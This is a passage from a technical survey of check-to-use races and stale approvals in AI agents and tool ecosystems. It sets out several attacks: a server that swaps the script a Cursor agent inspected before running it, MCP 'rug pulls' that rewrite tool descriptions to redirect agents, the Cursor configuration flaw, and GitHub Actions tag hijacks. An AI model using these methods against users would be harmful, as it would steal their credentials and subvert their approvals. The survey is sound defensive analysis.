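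In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested agents' database operations, such as restarting a job or changing someone's access, under the timing most favorable to an attacker. They forced another program's change into the gap between check and use. With a separate check just before writing, 45.5% of cases ended in unsafe writes, the same share as with no check.

A check made just before an action also has to examine whatever might have changed. Xu's defence compares screenshots and lists of open windows just before the click. It caught all 180 attacks that visibly changed the screen, with no false alarms, but almost none of the attacks that put a transparent layer over a web page, because the page looked identical. Jiang and colleagues' monitor reads the page's structure instead, so it can detect different changes, but it would miss a price change on the shop's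 server if the page still displayed the old price.

The monitor also misses changes made between a person's approval and the agent's last look at the page. If the manager approves an order at 9:00 and the agent opens the supplier's page at 9:20, monitoring begins at 9:20. A price that rose at 9:10 and then stayed the same would pass the check. To protect the manager's decision, the software would need to record what the manager relied on at 9:00 and compare it with the page before ordering.

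### What stopping on every change costs

Jiang and colleagues' monitor ignores some cosmetic changes, such as a new background colour, but it stops the agent for any other change it records, even if the change doesn't affect the planned action. In terms of their definition, it tests whether s_c ≠ s_u, although the danger comes only when the binding differs. They recognise that refreshed advertisements and moving widgets will cause needless pauses, but they didn't measure how many.

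This could interrupt the agent often. Suppose an advertisement on the page refreshes every 30 seconds and the agent takes ten seconds to plan each action. About one attempt in three would run into a refresh, so a task of 20 actions would stop about ten times before it finished. If prices on the page updated every few seconds, the agent might never act.

The benchmark wouldn't reveal this because it counts how often the agent does the wrong thing, not how often it finishes the task. An agent that refused to click on anything would also score a perfect 0%. All the cases were also chosen because something relevant changes, so stopping is always the safe choice.

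Each alert gives the user another decision to make, and people already accept nearly all of Claude Code's prompts. Someone who has dismissed nine alerts about advertisements probably won't read the tenth closely, even if it's about the price.

Zheng and colleagues did measure what is lost by stopping, though for databases rather than web pages. They paired changes that made an operation unsafe with changes that didn't. For example, an agent about to promote a snapshot (a saved copy of some data) to official use should stop if the snapshot fails validation, but can continue if someone only updates its audit record.

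| Rule for stopping | Harmless changes that stopped the operation | Operations completed safely, out of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| The record in question has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| A fact needed for safety no longer holds | 0% | 74.4% |

None of the three rules let through an unsafe write under the conditions the researchers specified. Many attempts involved harmful changes that should have stopped the operation, so the rules were not meant to complete every attempt. The mix of changes was scripted, and a real database might have far more or far fewer harmless ones.

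The most selective rule requires someone to list the facts that matter, a weakness that doesn't show up in the other figures. When Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that weren't on the list, the rule missed all five. Stopping on any change needs no list. The list is harder to write for a web page that a stranger controls than for a company's own database, because the page's owner decides how to present the price and what the buttons do.

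Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could freeze a small region of the page while the agent acts, or accept a click together with a condition, such as the button's identity, and carry out the click only if the condition still holds. Either would tie the check to the use, as conditional requests and transactions do elsewhere. Browser makers would have to add the feature, because outside agents currently have no general way to do this on web pages.

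### Races between one tool call and the next

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) studies a slower version of the race, in which one tool call reads something and a later one relies on it. For example, an agent might find a free hour in a shared calendar, but a colleague might take it before the agent tries to book it.

There is little research on check-to-use races. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) surveyed 39 papers and placed only two in that category, one by Lilienthal and Hong and one by Jiang and colleagues.

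Lilienthal and Hong started from AgentDojo, an existing set of tasks in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office software. They removed the tasks about prompt injection and those that needed only one tool call, which left 66. They read the reference solution for each task and labelled the task vulnerable if one call read something and a later call depended on it being unchanged. By this standard, 56 of the 66 were vulnerable.

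The label means that a badly timed change could cause trouble, not that anyone successfully attacked the agent. The 56 tasks mainly show how often office work consists of looking something up and then acting on it.

The researchers tried three defences, each at a different stage:

- Before planning, a model rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
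- During the task, a monitor watched for risky pairs of tool calls. GPT-4o had drawn up the list of pairs from the tools' descriptions. The monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable reference solutions, but only 14% of the vulnerable sequences that the agent itself produced.
- At the tool calls themselves, the software fused two risky calls into one, so that the model no longer had to read the first result before making the second call. In the messaging environment, the average gap between the calls fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

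Rewriting the requests achieved little because they were already specific. A request to check a calendar and then make a booking involves both steps however it is worded. The monitor did poorly because a tool's description doesn't show how an agent will use the tool. For example, reading a file and then sending a message is risky only if the message depends on the file.

Fusing the calls greatly shortened the gap between the read and the write, to 0.07 seconds. It suits a step like the office plan's purchase, where the rule is to buy if the total is at most $600 and applying it takes no judgement. It wouldn't suit choosing a hotel from its reviews, because the model has to read the first result before it can decide what to do. The paper describes the fused calls as atomic, but another program could still make a change during the 0.07 seconds unless the underlying service prevents it.

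With all three defences in place, the share of executed tasks containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. Out of 66 tasks, that would be a drop from about eight to about five. A vulnerability here means a risky sequence of calls, not a successful attack or harm to users.

The 12% starting point is also puzzling, since the researchers had judged 55 of the agent's plans vulnerable, or 83% of the tasks. They don't explain the difference. The 12% may count only what the automatic monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 is also about eight. If so, both figures left out most of the vulnerable sequences, and the fall to 8% is weak evidence of how many remained.

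The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is now several generations old. A current model might plan differently, list risky pairs more accurately or take a different amount of time between calls, so the defences' figures are out of date. The count of 56 tasks is less dated, because people made it by reading the reference solutions rather than by observing the model's behaviour.

### Inspecting one script and running another

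In the office plan, the agent downloads the supplier's script and runs it. A careful agent might read the script first, but doing so made no difference in a case the security company Arnica reported in March 2026. *Bypassing Cursor Agents Guardrails through a Script Inspection Design Flaw* (Lavi, 2026) describes a test of the agent in Cursor, a code editor, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model.

Lavi set up a website for an invented tool and asked the agent to install it. The agent searched the web for the tool, downloaded the installation script, read it, and examined the program that the script would install. It concluded that everything looked safe and ran the installation command given on the website:

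`curl -sSL <address> | bash`

This command downloads whatever is at the address and then runs it. The agent had just inspected a copy of the script, but the command downloaded the script again instead of running that copy. When Lavi's server received a second request from the same client within five minutes, it returned a different script. This one read the secret keys stored in the developer's environment and sent the first three characters of a GitHub access token to the server, which was enough to show that the attack worked without exposing the full token.

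A web server doesn't need the maze or careful timing that the 2005 attackers relied on, because it receives each request and can send a different response every time. Checking the address repeatedly before running the command wouldn't help if the server could distinguish inspections from the final download, since it could return the harmless script for every inspection.

Cursor classed the report as out of scope, arguing that the user had told the agent to install software from an untrusted host. This argument has some merit, since the agent refused some of Lavi's earlier, less convincing attempts, and installing unknown software is risky with or without an agent. Lavi answers that the harmful instructions could also come from a compromised code project or from documentation that looks legitimate. The report is a demonstration by a company that sells security tools, and it gives no success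 rate. Cursor's own Composer 1.5, a weaker model, ran the command without reading the script, so the switch wasn't necessary with that model.

To prevent this, the agent should save the script once, inspect the saved copy and run that same copy. The server then gets no second request, so it can't send a different script. The saved file has to be somewhere that untrusted programs can't write, or the file-system race comes back. A remote server can't change a file in a private folder on the developer's machine.

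Running the saved copy protects only what is in it. Lavi's harmless script also downloaded a program when it ran, and checked its hash against a value from the same server. Even if the agent had run the script it inspected, the server could have sent a different program and a matching hash.

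## Approvals that outlast what was approved

In the attacks on files and web pages, the attacker had to make a change between a check and the action that relied on it. A standing approval removes the need for that timing. The user decides once, in state s₀, and the decision also covers actions in states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, over days or months. An attacker can make the change at any time in that period without facing another check, since the purpose of a standing approval is to skip further checks.

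### What a standing approval attaches to

Suppose the office agent runs the supplier's installation script every week, and the manager eventually clicks "always allow". To recognise the script next time, the software has to save something such as the script's address, its hash, or the supplier's digital signature (a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce).

| What the approval attaches to | What it would cover in the office | What can change without a new question |
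|---|---|---|
| A name | Whatever script is at the supplier's address | The script's contents, and who controls the address |
| A publisher | Any script with the supplier's signature | Everything the supplier releases, and anything a thief signs with a stolen key |
| Content, through its hash | The script the manager approved, character for character | Programs and data that the script fetches when it runs |
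| A kind of action | Any script that runs in Python | Which script runs, where it came from and what it does |

People often choose the broadest of these. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands by June 2026. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python to run anything, which is about as broad in practice.

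These rules also accumulate. Wang and colleagues observe that each "always allow" widens an agent's permissions, and that products have no systematic way to narrow them again. A rule someone created for one afternoon's job can still apply a year later.

### The Cursor configuration flaw

Cursor, the code editor in Lavi's test, can start tool servers on the user's own machine. A configuration file in the project folder lists each server's name and the command that starts it. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, a report for the security firm Check Point, showed how an attacker who can edit a shared project could abuse this file:

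1. The attacker adds an entry with a harmless command, such as `echo`, which only prints text.
2. A colleague opens the project, and Cursor asks whether to allow the new entry. The colleague agrees.
3. The attacker keeps the entry's name but replaces its command with one that gives the attacker remote control of the colleague's machine.
4. The colleague updates the project or reopens Cursor, which runs the new command without asking. It does so again every time the colleague opens the project.

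Cursor had saved the approval under the entry's name and never checked whether the command had changed since the colleague saw it. The attacker could wait a day or six months between steps 2 and 3. Someone who can edit a shared project can do harm in other ways, such as hiding malicious code in it, but this attack only required the colleague to open the editor.

Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The problem wasn't mentioned in the release notes, so Charikov and colleagues tested the new version. Any change to an entry, even an added space, now brings up the prompt again.

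This ties the approval to the text of the entry, which can refer to other content by name. In Check Point's demonstration, the malicious entry ran a file called `shell.bat`. If a colleague approved an entry that ran a harmless `shell.bat`, an attacker could later edit that file, and comparing configurations would show no difference.

### Tools that change on someone else's server

Many tool servers run on machines that the user doesn't control. The agent's client program fetches the list of tools from the server and gives the model each tool's name, description and expected inputs. The model relies on the description to decide how to use the tool, so the server's operator can redirect an agent by rewriting a sentence. For example, the operator of an ordering tool might add an instruction to attach the customer's contact list to every order. Security researchers call a harmful change made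 after approval a "rug pull".

The current specification of the Model Context Protocol allows a server's tools to change over time. It recommends that a server that supports change notices send them to any client that has subscribed. It also recommends that clients ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and make clear which tools the model can use. It requires clients to distrust a server's annotations, which are its own statements about how a tool behaves, unless they trust the server. Its provisions on tools neither require nor recommend that a client keep the definition a user approved, compare it with the current one and ask again if they differ. The notices offer little protection against a dishonest operator, who can choose not to send them. *MCP-38* (March 2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, reported that clients didn't alert users when a tool's definition changed.

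Changes are common, and most are probably innocent. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the protocol's public registry, which listed 21,643 servers. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or address. About 370 had kept their registered name but moved to a different host, which could be a hijacking or just a new hosting company. Kraishan didn't run the servers to check which it was.

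Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days. On a typical day 1.47% of entries changed. If changes struck entries at random, the share that had changed after 30 days would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^30 ≈ 36%

The measured share was only 11.9%, because the same entries kept changing. The most active 5% produced 61% of all changes, while three quarters of the entries that Bharti observed often enough never changed. Most approvals of a registry entry would therefore stay accurate for months, but a user has no easy way to tell which ones.

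The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so both studies could miss a rewritten tool description. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) looked at the tools themselves and found that later versions had modified 32.5% of the original ones and deprecated another 22.1%.

### Signed and versioned definitions

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose an extension to the protocol that would make clients notice such changes. The tool's provider would sign a definition containing its name, description, inputs, version number and required permissions. The client would then follow these steps:

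1. Check the signature against the provider's public key, and reject the tool if it doesn't match.
2. Look for a definition of this tool that the user has already approved. If there is none, ask.
3. If the version number is the same, compare the hashes of the two definitions. If they differ, someone changed the definition without renumbering it, so ask again.
4. If the version is newer, ask again. If it is older, allow, warn or block according to a policy.
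5. Once the user agrees, save the new version number, hash and permissions.

This would catch the rewritten ordering tool at step 3 or 4. But a signature shows only who issued a definition, and a provider who turns dishonest can sign a harmful one.

The definition is also only a description of the tool. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, the operator of a tool called Daily Wallpaper changes its server code to search the user's documents for financial files, but still labels the tool version 1.0. They suggest that the definition include a hash of the tool's interface with its server, so that a change to the interface would force a new version. However, the operator could still change the code behind the interface without changing the interface. Bhatt and colleagues published code to show that the scheme is feasible, but no measurements of how well it works.

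One can also test what a tool does. *ProbeID* (2026) sent identical requests to 16 servers over 77 days. From day 22 onward, seven tools gave different answers than they had originally, although every server still reported the same version. One of the seven reported current conditions, which are supposed to change, so a client that asked for approval again after every different answer would often do so for no reason. In a simulated rug pull, the paper's behaviour check reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%.

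### An email tool that turned harmful

The package `postmark-mcp`, which let agents send email through the Postmark service, became harmful in September 2025. According to Koi, a security firm, 15 versions worked properly before version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's own server. *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in OSV's public vulnerability database, also records that the package became malicious in that version.

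People who approved an earlier version and then updated received the harmful change after approval. Anyone who first installed version 1.0.16 approved a tool that was already harmful, so a rule to ask again on every change wouldn't have helped them. Nobody has published the size of either group. Koi's estimate of 300 affected organisations assumes that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in use. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives just over 1,643 downloads in total, which is hard to reconcile with 1,500 every week.

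The outcome would have depended on what the approval covered. Koi found nothing else new in version 1.0.16, so comparing tool descriptions would probably have missed the change, while comparing version numbers or package hashes would have caught it. An approval limited to packages published by Postmark would have excluded this one from the start, because another developer had copied Postmark's official code and released it under the same name.

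Under the scheme Bhatt and colleagues propose, users would have seen a prompt to approve version 1.0.16. After 15 good versions, many would probably have approved it.

### Do people read the prompts?

One objection to asking again on every change is that it teaches people to agree without reading. Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts in Anthropic's August 2026 figures, compared with 93% in its earlier report. These rates alone don't show carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly every command if nearly all of them were harmless.

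In a more direct experiment by Anthropic, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

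The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the result to support a product that replaces prompts. Fatigue within a session may explain the drop from 17% to 5%, but it can't be the main reason people miss dangerous commands, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a similar decline in real work over several months. They followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on specific lines in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming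 more lenient in general. But the agents' code may have improved, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of its quality.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts, especially under time pressure. A long record of approvals is therefore weak evidence that someone wants to grant standing approval.

None of these studies tested prompts about changed tools, which would be much rarer than prompts about commands. At Bharti's rates, someone with ten average servers would expect about one of them to change in a month, leading to around four prompts because servers that change tend to do so repeatedly. Anthropic describes developers facing dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day. Fatigue is therefore a better argument against asking about every action than against asking about every change. However, users could easily miss four important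 prompts a month if those prompts look like all the others.

### Asking only about material changes

A client could ask for approval again only when a change matters. Cursor asks again when a space is added, which usually wastes the user's attention. A client could ignore spacing but still ask about a new command, address or permission. Someone has to list in advance which changes matter, as with Zheng and colleagues' database rules. A client that asked only about new descriptions would do so for 3.3% of registry entries in a month instead of 11.9%, but it would miss a server that had moved to another host.

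The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance, since one line was enough to make `postmark-mcp` malicious. Providers can't be relied on to classify their own changes either, because a dishonest one would call them all minor.

### Showing what is different

A prompt could also show more. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, where 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent. Half the requests broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file it had built from the raw invoices.

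| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

When people saw more information, they approved fewer unsafe requests, but they also took longer and rejected a few more harmless ones. The benefit of rearranging the facts is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the last display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. In ordinary work, people also see far fewer bad requests than in this study, so they would probably be less alert.

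The study concerned an agent's actions, not updates to its tools. For an update, the prompt could show the old and new versions side by side, but an office manager might not understand the new line in `postmark-mcp`. Anyone would understand a plain statement that the tool will now copy every email to another address. Writing that statement requires software that can work out what the update does, and the monitor built by Hossain and colleagues missed about one in ten violations in a separate test.

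### Letting a policy decide

If people don't read prompts, rules written in advance could be used instead. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three arrangements with 113 people from outside the software industry. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group allowed or denied each action individually. Another decided only on the actions that an automated reviewer referred to them. The third began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

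The people who wrote rules did worst, stopping about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 59.6% for those who decided on each action and 53.9% for those with the automated reviewer. The difference between the rule-writing and automated-reviewer groups wasn't statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writing group later, so assignment to the groups wasn't fully random.

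The rules themselves did little harm. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, only 15 ran under an "allow" rule, and participants had approved the other 133 when asked. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for them to make later. They wrote only 16 "never" rules, but these blocked all 31 unwanted actions they covered.

An automated reviewer can make those decisions instead. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. While it is on, auto mode also suspends standing rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run. But the danger in that experiment was visible in the commands themselves. A request to send an email through `postmark-mcp` would have looked the same in version 1.0.15 as in version 1.0.16, so a reviewer that saw only the request would have had no reason to block it.

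## Pinning: fixing content before it is approved

A reviewer could tell version 1.0.15 of `postmark-mcp` from version 1.0.16 if the approval request included the package's hash. Pinning means referring to content by its hash, so that software rejects anything that doesn't match. In the notation used earlier, pinning moves the content out of the external state s and into the action c. If the supplier's script changes after the manager approves it, the agent either runs the approved version from a saved copy or runs nothing.

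### Hashes as commitments

In cryptography, a commitment lets someone fix a message now and reveal it later. The sender computes a short value, Com(m, r), from the message m and a random number r, and sends it to the receiver. To open the commitment, the sender reveals m and r, and the receiver repeats the calculation to check that the values match. Two people can toss a coin by phone this way if one commits to heads or tails before the other guesses.

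The coin toss depends on two properties of the commitment, binding and hiding. Binding means the sender cannot find two different messages that open the same commitment, and so cannot switch from heads to tails after hearing the guess. Hiding means the committed value doesn't reveal the message before the sender opens it.

An approval needs binding but mostly not hiding, because the manager is supposed to read the script. A plain hash, with no random number, is therefore enough, although it hides short messages badly. If a company published the hash of an approved price below $1,000, anyone could hash all 100,000 possible prices in cents and see which one matched.

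The difficulty of swapping in a harmful script depends on whether the attacker acts before or after approval. An intruder who breaks in after the manager has approved an honest script must find a second script with the same hash, which would take about 2^256 attempts with SHA-256. Binding must also hold against a dishonest supplier, who can prepare a harmless script and a harmful one together before approval. The supplier can use any pair that share a hash, and finding one would take only about 2^128 attempts.

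Git has traditionally used an older method, SHA-1. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, and Git and GitHub now check for the known way of making such pairs. Nobody has publicly shown how to make a file that matches the SHA-1 hash of one that someone else wrote honestly.

### Pinning the supplier's script

In the office, pinning the installation script would work like this:

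1. Before asking for approval, the agent's software downloads the script once and saves it in a folder that no other program can write to.
2. It computes the SHA-256 hash of the saved file.
3. It shows the manager the script, the address it came from and the hash.
4. If the manager approves, it records the hash as part of the plan.
5. At 9:20 it reads the saved file into memory, computes the hash again, and runs the copy in memory only if the hashes match. Otherwise it stops and asks again.

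Ordinary software should do all this, since a language model might miscopy a 64-character string. The last step reads the file only once, because hashing it and then opening it again by name would bring back the race from the Unix examples. The hash also has to come from the copy the manager saw, not from the server that supplies the download, as it did in Lavi's test of Cursor.

If one computer did everything within twenty minutes, a well-protected saved copy would be enough. A hash is useful when the plan runs next month or on forty machines, because each machine can download the script again, from the supplier or anyone else, and check that it is the approved one.

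### One hash for many files

Some systems use the hash as the content's name, which is called content addressing. Git identifies each commit, or saved version of a project, by a hash. Container images, which package a program with the files it needs, can be named by a tag or by a hash, called a digest. The name `supplier/tool:2.1` uses a tag, which the publisher can usually move to a different image. If the name is `supplier/tool@sha256:` followed by the digest's 64 characters, the downloading program can reject an image that doesn't match.

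A single hash can cover a whole folder. Suppose the supplier's package contains a script, a, and a subfolder with two settings files, b and d. Leaving out the file names, which a real system also includes, and writing ‖ for joining two values, the software computes:

h_sub = H(H(b) ‖ H(d))

h_top = H(H(a) ‖ h_sub)

Changing one letter of d changes H(d), which changes h_sub and then h_top, so someone who approves h_top has fixed the contents of all three files. This arrangement is called a Merkle tree, and it works the same way for thousands of files. A Git commit also includes the hash of the previous commit, so its hash fixes the project's history as well.

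The tree covers only the files in it. If the script installs packages from elsewhere, those packages need their own hashes, which programmers keep in a lock file. Semgrep's *The best free, open-source supply-chain security tool?* describes a lock file as a record of the exact version of every dependency, including, in a good format, the dependencies of dependencies. Its sample entry for the Python package `click` lists version 8.0.3 and two permitted hashes. Some formats record versions without hashes, so the lock file can't be used to check whether a package's contents have changed.

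A lock file sits inside the project, so the project's hash covers the lock file, which in turn covers the packages. The script in SafeDep's demonstration had no such protection.

### The tj-actions compromise

GitHub stores code projects, called repositories, and runs automated jobs for them. A workflow file lists the steps of a job, such as testing each proposed change, and a step can call an action, a small program that someone else may maintain. A workflow resembles a plan with a standing approval, because a developer reviews it once and GitHub runs it many times, often with access to the project's passwords and tokens. GitHub's security roadmap (2026) explains that GitHub looks up the actions a workflow names when the workflow runs, and that those names can be tags.

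`tj-actions/changed-files` is a GitHub action that lists the files a proposed change affects. More than 23,000 repositories used it, according to OSV's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025). Esler's *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised* (2025) reports that on 14 March 2025 an attacker compromised the action and pointed all 361 of its version tags at one malicious commit. Workflows that called the action by tag ran the malicious code the next time they ran, even though nobody had edited them. The code searched the memory of the machine running the job and printed any secrets it found to the job's log, which anyone can read if the repository is public.

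The people who ran tj-actions had themselves relied on a tag that moved. Unit 42's *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (2025) reconstructs the route:

1. On 11 March, the attacker moved the `v1` tag of an action called `reviewdog/action-setup` to a malicious commit, and moved it back an hour and 50 minutes later.
2. One of the tj-actions workflows used a second action, which called reviewdog's. When it ran, it leaked a token that could write to the tj-actions repositories.
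3. The attacker first went after Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company. At 15:10 on 14 March, the workflow of `agentkit`, its toolkit for AI agents, ran a malicious version of `changed-files` and leaked a token with write access.
4. A Coinbase maintainer removed the workflow at 16:37, and the company later said the attack had done no damage. Twenty minutes after the removal, the attacker moved the tags for everyone.

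In a later update, Unit 42 (2025) traced the campaign back to November 2024.

The 23,000 figure is the number of users of the action, and far fewer lost anything. SignMyCode's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack* reports that the security firm Endor Labs counted 614 repositories that ran the malicious version and 218 that exposed credentials in public logs. Most of those credentials were GitHub tokens that expire within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *GitHub Action supply chain attack less impactful than thought*, though some repositories leaked longer-lived credentials for services such as Amazon's cloud.

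A workflow that named `changed-files` by the full hash of an earlier commit was safe, because GitHub had no tag to look up. With write access, the attacker could add commits and move tags, but couldn't put different code behind an existing hash. According to Cycode, a security firm, workflows were exposed if they referenced the action by a branch, a tag or the hash of the malicious commit.

### The same attack on Trivy in 2026

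A year later, attackers moved the tags of Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security. They had stolen a token in late February 2026, and Aqua Security says it replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March, the attackers redirected 76 of the 77 tags of `trivy-action`, which runs the scanner in workflows, and all seven tags of `setup-trivy`, a helper. GCVE's *GHSA-69FQ-XP46-6X23* (2026) records that `trivy-action` stayed compromised for about 12 hours.

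The advisory published by Docker shows how much depended on the form of the reference:

| How a workflow referred to `trivy-action` | What it ran during the attack |
|---|---|
| Any version tag except 0.35.0 | Malicious code |
| The tag 0.35.0 | The original code |
| The hash of a safe commit from after 9 April 2025 | The original code |
| The hash of a commit from before that date | The original action, which could then call a malicious `setup-trivy` |

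Commits from before April 2025 didn't pin the helper. Users who pinned the action to one of those commits had done what security guides recommend, but they could still run the attackers' code because the action referred to the helper by name.

### What GitHub's rules now require

The tag 0.35.0 survived because it belonged to an immutable release, a feature GitHub made generally available in October 2025. GitHub's *Immutable releases are now generally available* (2025) says that nobody can change such a release's files or move its tag after publication. According to GitHub's documentation, nobody can reuse the tag's name either, even if the release is deleted. The protection covers only releases published after a project enables it. Aqua Security enabled it on 4 March, shortly before publishing 0.35.0, so its older tags could still be moved.

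People who use actions can protect themselves without waiting for maintainers. In August 2025 GitHub (2025) began to let administrators require full commit hashes in workflows. Adopting this requirement takes work. Semgrep's *Speedrunrunning SHA pinning for GitHub Actions org-wide* (2026) describes about 80 sets of code changes before the company could enforce the rule across some 350 repositories. A hash in the workflow also does not pin any actions that the pinned action calls by tag.

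Lock files for workflows, which GitHub (2026) made generally available on 28 October, deal with both problems. In an example from *Lock your GitHub Actions*, by the software developer van Kemenade (2026), the workflow names `actions/checkout@v7.0.1`, which a person can read, and the lock file records a commit whose hash begins 3d3c42e5. GitHub runs that commit even if the tag moves. The lock file also lists the actions that other actions call, which would have closed the gap in the older Trivy pins. Locking is optional unless an administrator requires it, so workflows can still follow tags.

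### Signatures and public logs

A hash identifies the content, while a signature shows whose key signed it. An approval tied to a signature lets urgent fixes through, but it doesn't pin the content, and attackers can abuse it without stealing the key. In the Trivy attack, they used a compromised account to start the project's release automation, which published a malicious version 0.69.4. If release automation signs everything it publishes, a malicious release like this one gets a valid signature.

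A hash identifies content but not its author. Commits in a fork, which is someone's own copy of a GitHub repository, can also be reached through the original project's address. A workflow could therefore appear to pin a trusted project while its hash points to a stranger's code. The attackers in March 2025 hid commits this way. StepSecurity's *Triaging Action Uses Imposter Commit* describes a check for pinned commits that belong to no branch of the named project, although a few legitimate releases also trigger it. Checking both the hash and the publisher is better than checking either alone.

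A public log can help a new user find out whether everyone else is getting the same release, which neither check can do. The log lists each release with its hash, and its operator can add entries but cannot secretly rewrite them. The programming language Go has such a log for packages. If a server gives one person a version 2.1 that differs from the one in the log, that person's software can detect the mismatch. Publishers can also watch the log for releases they never made.

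Such logs usually store their entries in a Merkle tree, so a user can check one entry without downloading the whole log. With about a million entries, 20 hashes are enough to prove that a particular release is included, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million.

The reviewdog attack shows why a lasting record is useful. The attacker put the tag back within two hours, and Unit 42 reports that GitHub's audit log didn't record tag changes for organisations on the free plan. Comparing public records can also help. Three days after the Trivy tags moved, attackers published Trivy images numbered 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 on Docker Hub, a container image-sharing site, and a message on Openwall (2026) pointed out that GitHub had no matching releases. But a log only preserves such evidence, so somebody still has to check it, and a malicious release that everyone receives will match its log entry.

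### Pinned code that downloads something else

Even if the supplier's script is pinned, it may download the newest version of a program. The most direct solution is to pin that program too, along with everything it downloads in turn, as a lock file does for packages.

The lock file in van Kemenade's workflow covers actions, but not what commands fetch. For example, one command installs GitHub's own tool for checking lock files and identifies it by a version tag, v0.4.1. In GitHub's public discussion, *Help Shape Workflow Dependency Locking*, the maintainer of one action objected that no lock file could list all the outside dictionaries the action might use, because that depends on what each user configures. That is true of the action in general, but each user chooses a finite number of dictionaries and could pin those.

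Installing a package can also run more code than the user expects. npm, the main package manager for JavaScript, ran installation scripts from every nested dependency until GitHub decided to turn them off by default in version 12 (The Hacker News, *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default*, 2026). With the scripts off, fewer programs run during installation, but a package's ordinary code still runs when someone uses it.

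Cutting off the network is a blunter remedy, but it also blocks downloads that nobody listed. The agent could fetch and check everything first, then run the script offline. If the script needs a missing file, it will fail, which is inconvenient but safe. If the script has to contact a licence server, the agent can allow that one address, but the server's replies won't be fixed before approval.

The tj-actions attack would have failed without network access, because the malicious commit downloaded its memory-searching program from another web page. StepSecurity noticed the attack because of that request (Sharma, 2025, *Harden-Runner detection*). But the attack wrote the stolen secrets to the job's log instead of sending them to the attacker, so a network block wouldn't have stopped it if the whole program had been in the commit. In March 2026, GitHub's own machines still allowed all outgoing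 connections, but the company announced a firewall that would run outside the job's machine and restrict them.

Pinning cannot fix the behavior of a service that runs on someone else's computer. The agent can hash a price it received at 9:00, but the shop can still charge a different price at 9:20. It can hash a tool's description, but the operator can still change the tool's code, as in the Daily Wallpaper example. If the operator publishes the program, a company can pin a copy and run it on its own machine. This works for a tool that converts files, but not for one that reports the supplier's stock.

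### Pinning something nobody has read

Pinning a script keeps it from changing, even if it is harmful. When GitHub (2026) announced the preview of its lock files, it warned that locking doesn't determine whether a dependency is safe and told users to review dependencies first. Few people will read every package in a long lock file, and an office manager may not be able to read even one script. A finished program's hash also doesn't show whether the program was built from the reviewed source code.

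A hash makes it easier to rely on someone else's review. If the company's IT department has reviewed a script and recorded its hash, the manager can approve that hash without understanding the code. A review of "the supplier's script" would be much less useful, because nobody could be sure it covered the same text.

Pinning reduces exposure to short attacks even if nobody reads the pinned content. A project that ran `trivy-action` every hour from one of the moved tags would have run malicious code about 12 times during the 12-hour attack. If it had instead pinned the action by hash and updated the pin at a random time once a month, its chance of updating during the attack would have been 12 in 720, or about 1.7%. A project that did update during the attack would have kept the malicious version until it changed the pin again.

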